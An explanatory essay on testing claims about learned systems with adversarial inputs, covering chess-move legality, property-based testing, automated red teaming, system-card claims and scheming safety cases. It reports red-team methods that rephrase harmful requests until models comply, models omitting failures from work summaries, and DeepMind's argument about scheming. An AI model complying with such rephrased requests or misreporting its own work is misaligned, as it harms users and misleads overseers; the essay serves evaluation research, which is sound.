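# Testing Claims About Learned Systems with Adversarially Generated Inputs

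## What it is to test a claim about a learned system

Adversarial testing checks a statement about a system's behaviour by generating inputs intended to show that the statement is false. It suits systems that learn from data, because their makers cannot tell whether such statements are true by reading the code.

Suppose someone claims that a language model plays only legal chess moves. The model was trained on millions of games, written as lists of moves, and can continue a game from any point. To test the claim, an opponent plays white against the model and chooses, from its own legal moves, the ones most likely to draw an illegal reply. A single illegal reply shows that the claim is false.

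Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, ran this test on 24 models. On games not used in training, the models with the most training data chose a legal move between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. But all 24 made illegal moves against the opponent. One model, with a legal-move rate of 99.86% on ordinary games, made an illegal move in 97% of its 1,000 games against the strongest opponent.

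### Why the code does not settle the matter

A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data, not from a written program that specifies what to do on each input. The code that programmers write mostly describes how to combine an input with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, example by example, until the outputs fit the data. Each of the chess models, for instance, has 86 million parameters, and its code contains no rule for how a bishop moves.

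In a hand-written chess program, a reader can find the function that lists a bishop's legal moves, check it, and argue that it is correct for every position. The model has no such function. Whatever keeps its bishops on the diagonals is spread across its 86 million numbers. Anyone with the file can read them all, but that doesn't help much. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes large language models as "grown, not built". Researchers who looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts soon learned that the models don't work that way.

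Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside these models, has made progress without closing this gap. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full account of the mechanisms. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains that the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar turn by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier. These methods may well catch particular faults. But nobody can at present look through the weights of a large model and conclude that it will never do some particular thing, so most of the evidence about how a model behaves has to come from observing its behaviour.

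### Why a good average says little about "never"

The usual way to evaluate a learned system is to hold back part of the data, run the system on it and report the share of correct answers. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, point out that this measures average-case performance. It estimates how often the system is right on inputs drawn the same way as the test set. But a claim that a system never does something covers every input in some set, including inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

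Suppose a chess model plays a legal move 99.75% of the time and its errors are independent. In a game where it makes 75 moves, the chance of at least one illegal move is 1 − 0.9975⁷⁵, or about 17%. At 99.98%, the chance is still about 1.5%. Real errors are not independent, because they cluster in certain kinds of position, and an opponent can exploit this.

DeepMind's experiments with mazes show how an average can hide such a cluster. Agents (programs that act in a simulated environment) had to find a goal in three-dimensional mazes, and on average they did as well as people. When the researchers drew mazes at random, they almost never got one on which an agent was likely to fail, but they found such mazes when they searched for them. These mazes were surprisingly simple, and the agents still failed after the researchers removed many of the walls. In related tests, according to Kohli and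 colleagues, a search of this kind found in minutes failures that random testing would have taken days to find or might have missed altogether.

The average is still useful, for example to a developer choosing between two models. But it is the wrong kind of evidence for a claim that uses "always" or "never", just as a bridge's record in ordinary traffic is little evidence of the heaviest lorry it can bear.

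### The parts of a test

Any test of this sort has the same few parts, and most disputes about a result are about one of them.

A *claim* is a statement about the system's behaviour over a stated set of inputs, precise enough that some observation would count against it. For example, "After any legal sequence of moves that leaves the game unfinished, the model's next move is legal" is a claim. "The model understands chess" is not precise enough, because two people could see the model make an illegal move and disagree about whether that counts against the statement.

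The set of inputs a claim covers is its *input domain*. A failure outside this domain is not evidence against the claim. For example, if a claim is about legal chess games, it doesn't matter that the model answers with nonsense when its opponent moves a rook diagonally. This is why Balogh and Jelasity restrict their opponents to legal moves.

The *opponent* is the person, program or model that generates inputs to try to make the claim fail. It need not resemble a real attacker or anyone else who will interact with the system.

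The *judge* is whatever decides whether an output violates the claim, and its *verdict* is the pass or fail it gives to one output. In chess the judge is a short program that applies the rules. It handles even unusual cases, and it counted a violation when some of the models signalled the end of a game that was not over. Few claims can be judged this reliably. For "this assistant never gives an offensive reply", the judge has to be a person or another model, and either will sometimes be wrong. Software testers call the judge an oracle, and the difficulty of getting a good one the oracle problem.

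A *counterexample* is an input inside the domain together with an output that violates the claim. The judge can err, so an output it counts as a failure is not always a counterexample. The *attack success rate* is the share of adversarial attempts that the judge counts as failures of the system. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, treat it as the standard measure in this literature, and warn that the rate from one testing session may not be the same in the next.

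The *system under test* is the exact model, settings, instructions and tools on which the tests run, and a change in any of them makes a new system. The chess models, for instance, produce a probability for each possible continuation, and a further rule turns those probabilities into a move. In the main experiment, the rule was to take the most likely continuation every time. Balogh and Jelasity also tested the same weights with a different rule, which picked at random among the four most likely continuations. This made the models non-deterministic (able to give different outputs to the same input), and the opponents' success rates mostly rose.

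### Property-based testing

Much of this arrangement predates language models. In ordinary software testing, a programmer writes individual pairs of inputs and expected outputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) proposed a more general method for the functional programming language Haskell. The programmer writes a property that should hold for every input, and the tool generates random inputs, 100 by default, to look for one that violates it.

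Their first example is a function that reverses a list. Joining two lists and reversing the result should give the second list reversed, followed by the first list reversed. If the programmer writes the property with the two halves swapped by mistake, QuickCheck might report the lists [2] and [−2, 1] as a counterexample after a single test. Joining and reversing them gives [1, −2, 2], whereas the mistaken property would give [2, 1, −2].

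In that example the function was correct but the property was wrong, which happens often. Claessen and Hughes observed that the errors they found were split roughly equally among the program, the stated property and the code that generated the tests. They thought the errors in the properties were well worth finding, because each one exposed a misunderstanding of what the program did.

The technique is now called property-based testing, and programmers have ported QuickCheck to around 40 languages, according to Alastair Reid's notes on the paper (2020). Keles, Frank and colleagues, in *Deeper Properties for Programmable Testing*, describe a property as a universally quantified executable predicate, which is a statement of the form "for all inputs x, P(x)", where P is code that returns true or false. The tool generates values of x until one makes P false or it reaches a set limit. If it finds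 a counterexample, it tries smaller versions of that input and keeps any that still fail, a step called shrinking, which leaves the programmer with a short case to study.

Claessen and Hughes acknowledged the main danger, which is that a property can pass many tests that barely check it. They tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list, and the property passed all 100 tests, but in 43 of them the list was empty. In another run only 19 lists had more than one element, and it is easy to write a faulty insertion that works on such short lists. The property applied only to ordered lists, so the tool discarded every random list that was out of order, and long random lists are rarely in order. They fixed this by writing a generator that builds ordered lists directly. In a larger case, over 95% of the tests were near-trivial, and Claessen and Hughes wrote of a "false sense of security".

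Still, they had good reasons to generate inputs at random. Random testing competes well with more systematic methods on small functions, and Haskell programs break up naturally into small functions that a programmer can test one by one. A learned system is one enormous function that does not break up this way, and if its failures are confined to a narrow region of inputs, as they were with the mazes, 100 random inputs will almost certainly miss them. So the generator has to search for failures, a practice that comes from other work.

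### Red teaming

*Red teaming* means organised attempts by people or programs to make a system behave in ways its makers say it should not. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union alone. In the 1980s the National Security Agency began using red teams against classified computer systems, and commercial security firms later sold red teaming as a service.

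Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming began as a way of questioning a whole plan, including whether to go ahead with it, and that AI developers have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in finished models. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of the older practice in computer security, and that its practitioners should examine the ordinary software around a model as well as the model. Both criticisms seem fair, and they point to a limit of adversarial testing as defined here. It can show that a stated claim is false, but someone first has to think of the claim.

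Early work on language models relied on people to write the attacks. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic released 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes. Among models trained on human ratings of their answers, the larger ones were harder to attack. The other kinds of model showed no such trend.

People are slow and expensive, though, and they tend to think of the same things. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) automated the work. One language model wrote questions, the chatbot under test (a model with 280 billion parameters) answered them, and a third model, trained to recognise offensive text, classified the answers. The prompt for the first model was little more than a request for a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

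Perez and colleagues then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive. In the most aggressive version, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, so much of the higher rate came from finding one weakness thousands of times. The chatbot was the same in both runs, so the 3.7% and 40% rates depend on the question-writer as well as the chatbot.

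This set-up requires a judge before the search begins. But *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) argues that developers often do not know in advance what harmful output will look like. It proposes that they sample the model's outputs widely, build a measure of harm from what they see, and only then attack the model.

### What one failure proves, and what silence does not

Adversarial testing is attractive because a single valid counterexample refutes a claim about every input in a domain. A counterexample is valid if the input lies in the domain and the output violates the claim, no matter how many attempts the opponent needed or whether the input resembles anything a user would type. A single failure does not, however, refute a claim about a rate, such as "fewer than one reply in a thousand is offensive". Refuting that claim takes enough failures on inputs drawn in a suitable way.

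A refutation may also matter less than it sounds. Someone who wants a chess model for casual play, and can tolerate an illegal move every few hundred turns, loses nothing when an opponent refutes the claim that the model never makes one. They learn that they had been relying on a weaker claim, that illegal moves are rare.

When the search finds nothing, we can conclude much less. The opponent has tried only some inputs from a domain that is usually too large to exhaust, and the next one might have worked. A proof would have to cover all the inputs at once. Kohli and colleagues describe methods that do this by calculating limits on what a network can output for a whole region of inputs, but report that these methods do not scale easily to modern systems. They also report that many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks dropped to essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones.

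A search that finds no failure can still *corroborate* a claim, which means that a serious attempt to refute the claim did not succeed, and this supports it. How much support it gives depends on how likely the search was to find a failure if one existed. Perez and colleagues write that if no test draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk only on the distribution of cases tested.

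## Stating a claim so that a test can refute it

The claim that a model plays only legal chess moves is unusually easy to test because the rules of chess define which positions can occur and which moves are legal in each. Most claims about learned systems lack such rules, so a tester has to specify which inputs the claim covers and how to judge the outputs.

Let D be the input domain, S the system under test with its settings fixed, and P the property that the judge checks in each output. A claim about how often something happens also needs a distribution Q, which gives the probability of drawing each input from D. "The system never does that" means that for every x in D, the output S(x) satisfies P. "The system rarely does that" means that for an x drawn at random from Q, the probability that S(x) violates P is at most some number ε.

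What counts against a claim depends on its shape.

| Shape | Example | What refutes it | What corroborates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every move the model makes in a legal game is legal | One valid counterexample | A strong search of D that finds none |
| Rate | At most 1 reply in 1,000 on inputs from Q is offensive | More failures on inputs from Q than the claimed rate could plausibly produce | A large sample from Q with few failures |
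| Comparative | The new version fails less often than the old one on Q | Enough results on the same inputs, with the same judge, in which the new version does no better | A clear gap in favour of the new version |
| "Can" | Some prompt gets the model to do task T | Nothing, unless the claim lists the prompts and settings to try | One success, which settles it |
| "Cannot" | No prompt gets the model to do task T | One success | Serious attempts to elicit T that all fail |

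Suppose a developer claims that a system fails on at most one in 1,000 inputs drawn from a distribution Q. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs from Q would contain five or more failures only about 0.4% of the time, so five failures would be strong evidence against the claim. But five failures that an opponent found by searching would show only that the rate is not zero.

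### Comparisons

A comparative claim covers two systems, so one bad output from the newer system does not refute it. Like any other claim, it also needs a domain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its language model Claude Opus 4.8, compares the model with its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 refused 95.08% of requests for malicious help with coding, and Opus 4.7 refused 91.15%. When the tasks involved operating a computer for malicious ends, Opus 4.8 refused 81.70% and Opus 4.7 refused 89.29%. The claim that Opus 4.8 is "safer than the last version" is therefore true for coding but false for computer use, and it can't be judged true or false unless it specifies a domain.

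The grader also has to stay the same. Anthropic replaced the grading model in its tests of harmful requests and warned that scores for older models might differ from those in earlier system cards, because the new grader catches moderate violations that the old one tended to pass. A difference between the new model's score and an old published score could therefore partly reflect the change of grader.

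Some comparative claims are too vague to test. For example, Anthropic later wrote that Claude Opus 5 "performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8" on this group of tests. No result could refute that until someone states how large a difference would matter.

### "Can" and "cannot"

"The model can do T" means that the model does T with some combination of prompt, tools and settings, so one success establishes it. The same success refutes "The model cannot do T under any prompting", because that claim covers every way of prompting. A hundred failed attempts refute neither claim, though they are some evidence for the second.

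A single success may be luck. A model that guesses a four-digit code at random will be right about once in 10,000 tries, but it would be odd to conclude that it can crack codes. *Tracking and managing deemed abilities* (2021), a paper on the logic of ability, draws on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that doing something once, even by accident, is enough for a "simple ability" but not for the ability to do it intentionally. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) similarly distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present. A single success refutes only the claim that the capability is absent. Someone who needs the model to do T reliably should state a rate instead, such as "with this prompt, it does T at least nine times in ten".

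Claims that a model cannot do something often rest on testing it in only one way. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models reported whether the reasoning mode was on. They give the hypothetical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes in its abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. Such a study could refute at most the claim that GPT-4o mini diagnoses well at those settings. Gringras and Salahshoor add that nobody knows whether a newer model with better tools would have succeeded, since nobody ran that test.

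Small changes to the property also matter. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could help people develop new chemical or biological weapons, and it reworded that threshold shortly before it released Opus 4.8. A model used to meet the threshold if it could significantly help such people, but now it must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and argues that its earlier reasons for thinking a model fell short of the old threshold would also show that it falls short of the new one. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a model that misses the new threshold may still reach the old one. The objection seems right to the extent that the new threshold is higher, because Anthropic's argument covers only the inference from missing the old threshold to missing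 the new one.

Finally, the claim has to name the system in a way that always refers to the same version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes a family name such as "GPT-5", which covers a product line, from a snapshot identifier, which refers to one unchanging version. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. None of the nine providers in the study published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. A tester who finds a failure may therefore have tested a different model from the one the claim describes.

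### Rewriting one sentence

In the summary of the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic wrote that the model has "a much lower tendency than any previous model to fail to report flawed code". This is a typical vague claim, because a critic and a defender could look at the same test results and disagree about almost every term in it.

The property being tested needs to be specific enough to check. "Flawed code" could mean a hidden bug, a clumsy design or a program that does not run. In its test, Anthropic looked for specific events in a coding session: a test that did not pass, a requested feature that was still missing, or a design decision that the user had not approved. The model violates the property if its summary of the session omits such an event. This gives the judge a list to check against, but it misses any flaw that the people who wrote the list did not notice, and users may most need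 to hear about those flaws.

To set the claim's domain, Anthropic took coding sessions that had partly failed, placed them in the model's context as though the model had done the work, and asked for a summary. Every session therefore contains a known failure, but the claim no longer covers a model's reports on its own mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges this and adds that the sessions are shorter than many of those in which it sees the behaviour in real use.

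The judge has to decide how to treat a summary that only hints at a failure. One possible rule is to count a failure as reported only if a reader of the summary could tell what went wrong. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it will mark down some summaries that a patient user would have understood.

"Claude Opus 4.8" has to become a dated snapshot with a stated system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and a stated amount of reasoning. That leaves out how the model behaves inside products that give it other instructions. "Tendency" can become a rate over a stated collection of sessions, "any previous model" a list of names, and "much lower" a ratio that the tester chooses in advance. The result might be:

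> Sessions are drawn at random from collection C, and each contains one listed failure. According to judge J, this snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning on and no system prompt, omits the failure from its summary at most half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview do.

Anthropic's figures fit this claim. Opus 4.8 left out important events 3.7% of the time, and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, did so 27.6% of the time. Anthropic describes this as a fivefold drop, although the figures differ by a factor of about 7.5. If a large repeat of the test gave 20% for Opus 4.8 and 27.6% for Mythos Preview, it would refute the claim, even though Opus 4.8 would still do better. A tester satisfied with any improvement should choose a smaller ratio before running the test.

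### From system cards to tests

System cards contain many such sentences. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) used a method they call LEST to find out how many of them an outsider could test. They looked at what the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 said about mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements. Three researchers judged each one independently and settled disagreements by majority vote. They discarded 122, including plans for the future and descriptions of how an evaluation worked, and kept 56 claims.

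Of these, 29 were testable by prompting, meaning that someone could write prompts whose replies would be evidence for or against the claim. Among the other 27, eighteen concerned things that a user cannot observe, such as the model's internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat. Six concerned one component, such as a safety filter, in isolation from the rest of the system. For the remaining three, no prompt could objectively settle the question.

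Even a testable claim needs prompts that test it. The researchers selected 97 requests from SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark, that a model ought to refuse. For each claim, they considered whether the model's reply to each request on the same topic would bear on the claim. They linked a request to a claim if at least two of the three researchers thought it would. Only 17 of the 29 claims had any linked request. The benchmark would have left the other 12 untested, although its list of topics seems to cover them.

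The researchers also had to decide whether refusal was the right measure for each claim, and for most claims it was not. For example, one claim was that models will occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts, so a model that complies with one confirms the claim. Refusal suited 11 claims, and nine of those had linked requests. The researchers agreed with each other less on this decision than on any other (a kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so another team might have ended up with a somewhat different nine.

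The adversary was a simple program that altered the 97 requests by swapping in synonyms, adding or deleting adjectives and adverbs, changing "I" to "a person", paraphrasing, or replacing one identity group with another. It produced 1,836 variants without using the models' replies, so it could not refine attacks that had nearly worked. Claude had refused 94 of the original requests and GPT-5.5 had refused 93.

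Three judge models, voting by majority, flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but complied with a variant. The researchers checked every case by hand. In 159 of them the alteration had removed the harmful intent, and in 18 the researchers could not agree whether it had. Of the remaining 135 replies, 94 did not actually comply, and the researchers reached no clear verdict on 22. Only 19 cases, or 6.1%, were real failures, so a report based on the automated judges would have overstated the number about sixteenfold. The researchers did not check the replies that the judges had classed as refusals, which may include more failures.

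According to Moshood and colleagues, these 19 replies contradict six of the nine claims. But the number of bad replies and the number of contradicted claims have little to do with each other:

| Model and topic | Claims | Testable | Refusal suits | Linked to a request | Contradicted | Real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, mental health | 21 | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Claude, violent content | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
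| Claude, fairness | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5, violent content | 25 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5, fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

One reply from Claude contradicts four claims about mental health, because the researchers had linked the request it answered to all four. Claude's six failures on violent content contradict no claims, because none came from a request linked to either of the two claims on that topic. GPT-5.5's four failures on fairness also contradict no claims, because the researchers found none on that topic in its system card. A developer can therefore do better on this measure by making fewer claims.

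A claim described as "contradicted" may not have been refuted, because the researchers asked only whether a reply would be evidence against the claim. Much of what Anthropic reports about mental health consists of rates, such as a harmless reply to 99.05% of single requests that suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. If any of the four claims is about a rate, it could still be true after one bad reply.

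The fairness claim has a different problem, which is that its wording leaves out its domain. Anthropic had run the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which asks questions about people in short passages to see whether a model's answers lean on stereotypes. Opus 4.8 often answered that it could not tell, even when the passage contained the answer, and Anthropic commented that this "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs". Moshood and colleagues paired that comment with a request for racial slurs, and an altered version of the request got a list of slurs from the model five times out of five. This is a real failure, but Anthropic's comment was about the effect of abstaining on the benchmark, which does not cover requests for slurs. Moshood and colleagues acknowledge the context but still count the reply as evidence against the claim, because they read the last clause as a general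 statement about the model. Anthropic could have prevented the dispute by saying in the sentence that it applied only to the benchmark.

### A claim about what a score measures

Many learned systems produce a number instead of text. A law school might use a program that takes an applicant's test results and returns a score between 0 and 1, meant to measure how likely the applicant is to succeed. No judge can check that claim from one output, because nobody can observe "success" directly and one wrong prediction is compatible with the claim.

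Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, makes a claim like this testable by asking what else the score might be measuring. The idea comes from psychology, where a questionnaire about depression has discriminant validity if it does not turn out to be measuring something else, such as anxiety. The tester chooses some permissible proxies, which are observable outcomes that stand in for the intended one, and an impermissible proxy such as race. The claim becomes that the score predicts every permissible proxy better than it predicts the impermissible one. With f(X) for the score, Yⱼ for the permissible proxies, Z for the impermissible one and ℓ for a loss function, which measures how far a prediction is from the truth, this is

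E[ℓ(Z, f(X))] > E[ℓ(Yⱼ, f(X))] for every j.

Before comparing the losses, Coston refits the score to each outcome separately on held-back data, to compare how much the score reveals about each one. The statistical test then assumes the claim is false and rejects that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. A score that violates the claim has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Coston trained a simple model on law school admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. When gender was compared with these three outcomes, the model predicted gender worst for 45.7% of students, and the claim passed. When race was compared with them, the model predicted race best for 91% of students, and the claim did not pass. Another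 model, trained to hide race, did not pass either. Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It did not pass for age (whether the defendant was under 25) or for race, though the result for race was close, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

Despite the paper's title, this test cannot falsify the claim. It can only support the claim or give no verdict, and Coston says that a score can fail to gain support merely because the sample was too small. To try to refute the claim, a tester would reverse the test, starting from the assumption that the score predicts academic success better than race. The p-value for race in the law school data was close to 1, so the reversed test would almost certainly have rejected the claim.

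I would not put much weight on that result, however, because the comparison favours lopsided outcomes.

In the data, 93% of the students are white. Predicting a 93% chance of being white for every student gives an average log loss (a standard measure of prediction error) of about 0.25, while the best uninformed guess about above-median grades, 50%, gives 0.69. So even a score that carried no information would appear to predict race better than it predicts first-year grades, and refitting the score does not remove that advantage. This may be why the model trained to hide race still did not pass. Other evidence still supports the concern about the ordinary model. It scores a randomly chosen white student above a randomly chosen non-white one with probability 0.89, but a student with above-median first-year grades above one with below-median grades with probability only 0.63. Neither figure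 depends on how common each group is.

### What precision costs

Each step of the rewriting made the claim easier to refute but less like the question people started with. Parents want to know whether a chatbot is safe for their teenager, not how often a particular snapshot omits a listed failure on collection C. If we keep making the claim more precise, we may end up with claims that are true and well tested but of no interest to anyone.

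A precise claim need not be narrow. The claim about legal chess moves is precise, and it covers every game anyone could play. Precise wording also makes it clear when a claim is trivial, whereas vague wording can hide whether a change is large or small. Anthropic described Opus 4.8, without its safeguards, as "somewhat more capable" than Opus 4.7 on most of its cybersecurity tests. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* asks what that means and cites a test in which the models tried to break into the Firefox browser. Opus 4.8 produced a fully working attack on 8.8% of targets, and Opus 4.7 on 1.2%.

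Narrow claims also matter because broad ones imply them. If a chatbot is safe for teenagers, then it does not encourage a 14-year-old to starve herself, however she phrases the question. A counterexample to the narrow claim therefore also refutes the broad one. Passing the narrow test supports the broad claim only if the tested cases are a good guide to the rest, and that needs an argument.

Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind tested the model for two narrower abilities, stealth and awareness of its own situation, and argued that a model would need both to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or specified whether the system included tools and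 long-term memory. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also attacked the step from the narrow claims to the broad one. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do so. The reviewers gave two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, $1 billion in losses, but one case is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. DeepMind could reply that its claim covered only oversight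 inside Google, but it would then have to show that a faulty change could not get through Google's checks in the same way.

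## The test generator as an opponent in a game

Testing a claim about every input in a domain can be treated as a game between one player who looks for an exception and another who defends the claim. Logicians have used such games to explain what "every" and "some" mean, and software testers later used them to design tests. Treating testing as a game clarifies what a lost round proves. It also requires the tester to decide what to assume about a system that can respond to one input in several ways.

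### A sentence as a game

The idea is older than computing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games*, the philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested in 1898 that "every" and "some" differ in who chooses the object. In the late 1950s the logician Leon Henkin used a game to interpret infinitely long sentences, and Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the method to the other parts of logic.

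In the game for a sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that p(x, y)", the opponent chooses x, and the defender, who has seen x, chooses y. The defender wins if p(x, y) holds, and otherwise the opponent wins. For "A and B", the opponent chooses which half the defender must defend. For "A or B", the defender chooses, and for "not A", the players swap roles.

A *strategy* is a rule that tells a player what to choose after any earlier moves, and a *winning strategy* wins whatever the other player does. The sentence is true exactly when the defender has a winning strategy. In the two-move game above, such a strategy is a function f such that p(x, f(x)) holds for every x. These games end after a fixed number of moves, so exactly one player has a winning strategy.

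Abdelmeged (2013), in *Computational Problem Solving Using Generalized Semantic Games*, plays a round for the claim that for every x between 0 and 1 there is a y between 0 and 1 such that

xy + (1 − x)(1 − y²) ≥ 0.5.

The opponent chooses x = 0, which reduces the left side to 1 − y². The defender answers y = 0 and wins, because the left side is then 1, above 0.5. This one round is weak evidence for the claim, since the opponent may have chosen badly. But the defender can win every round by answering 0 when x is at most 0.5 and 1 otherwise. The left side equals 1 − x when y = 0 and x when y = 1, so under this rule it never falls below 0.5, and the claim is true.

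A careless defender can lose a round even though the claim is true. For example, if the opponent chooses x = 1, the left side becomes y, and the defender loses by answering y = 0.2.

Paul Lorenzen proposed a related game in 1958 and developed it with Kuno Lorenz. A proponent states a thesis and an opponent challenges it. If the thesis is "if p and q, then p", the opponent grants "p and q" and the proponent asks for the first half. The opponent has to state p, and the proponent repeats it and wins. Neither player checks whether p is true, because Lorenzen's games test whether a sentence holds whatever its parts mean. Hintikka's games are about particular objects, and he called them "outdoor games" in a passage quoted in Northeastern University's *Wikipedia for Formal Science*. Testing a learned system is an outdoor game in this sense, since someone has to run the system to find out who won.

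The distinction between a single play and a strategy is useful in adversarial testing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains that in Lorenzen's tradition, winning or losing one play does not show whether the thesis is true. This is consistent with the rule that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, because the two statements are about different claims. For example, "In every unfinished chess game there is a legal move" is true by the rules of chess, so no model's mistake could refute it. "This model always finds a legal move" means that the model's particular function is a winning strategy, so a single lost play refutes it.

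When Balogh and Jelasity's opponents beat all 24 of their chess models, they refuted a claim about each model, but not the claim that someone could train a model of this kind to play only legal moves.

### The Scientific Community Game

In *The Scientific Community Game*, Abdelmeged and Lieberherr turned games like these into a competition for students and researchers. They based it on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people make refutable claims and then test them hard.

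One player, the proponent, makes a claim from an agreed family. Each family has a *refutation protocol*, which specifies what each player must supply and in what order. For a claim of the form "for every x there is a y", the opponent supplies x, the proponent supplies y, and a predicate that both can compute decides the winner.

Let C(c) be the claim in Abdelmeged's example with the number c in place of 0.5. If the proponent puts forward C(0.5), the opponent has three options:

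| Opponent's decision | Who then defends what | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | The proponent defends C(0.5) | The winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1 |
| Strengthen, for example to C(0.6) | The opponent defends C(0.6) | If the defence succeeds, the opponent gains the distance between the claims and the proponent loses it; if it fails, the opponent loses 1 and the proponent gains 1 |
| Agree | The opponent defends C(0.5) | Nothing if the defence succeeds; if it fails, the opponent loses 1 and the proponent gains 1 |

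An opponent who agrees still has to defend the claim, so agreeing is no way to avoid a hard problem.

Without a safeguard against trivial claims, a cautious player could propose C(0) every time, and nobody could refute it because the left side is never negative. Northeastern University's *Scientific Community Game (SCG)* describes two remedies. The organisers can restrict players to a list of nontrivial claims, or opponents can score by defending a stronger claim. The proponent can refute an opponent who strengthens the claim too far. Working out the best y for each x shows that C(c) is true up to c = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. If the opponent strengthens to C(0.7), the proponent can reply with x = 0.55, and no y brings the left side above 0.62.

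In most adversarial testing of learned systems, the tester cannot propose a stronger claim than the developer's and defend it. Suppose a developer claims only that its model refuses at least half of all harmful requests, and the model in fact refuses 95%. A red team would report that it could not refute the claim, which would sound like a good result. Under the rules of the game, the red team could instead claim that the model refuses at least 90% and try to defend that. This doesn't help when a developer makes no claim.

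Losing a round does not by itself show that the claim is false. Abdelmeged gives two possible explanations for a loss: the player took the wrong side of the claim, or took the right side and then made a bad choice during play. Northeastern University's *The Essence of the Quantifier Game* describes the aim as "showing inconsistency, not logical falsity". The inconsistency is that the loser failed to do what they had undertaken to do. A player can also win while defending a false claim if the opponent is weak. Since it isn't always possible to decide whether a claim is true, Abdelmeged and Lieberherr award points only for what happened in play.

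Some claims in the game, however, are about the players. Abdelmeged and Lieberherr show that adding a step to a protocol can turn a claim about a set of problems into the claim that the proponent solves them at least as well as the opponent. In another Northeastern example, a programmer, Alice, claims that her program meets its specification, and Bob wins if he finds an input on which it doesn't. Here a lost round does refute the claim, because the claim is about Alice's program, and most claims about learned systems are of this kind.

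### Test cases for a printer

In a game from logic, the round ends after the defender gives one answer. Real systems often take many steps, and sometimes they act without waiting for the tester. Van den Bos and Stoelinga (2018) study this case in *Tester versus Bug*. They start from a specification that consists of a set of states and, for each state, the inputs the system accepts and the outputs it may produce. The tester chooses inputs and the system chooses outputs.

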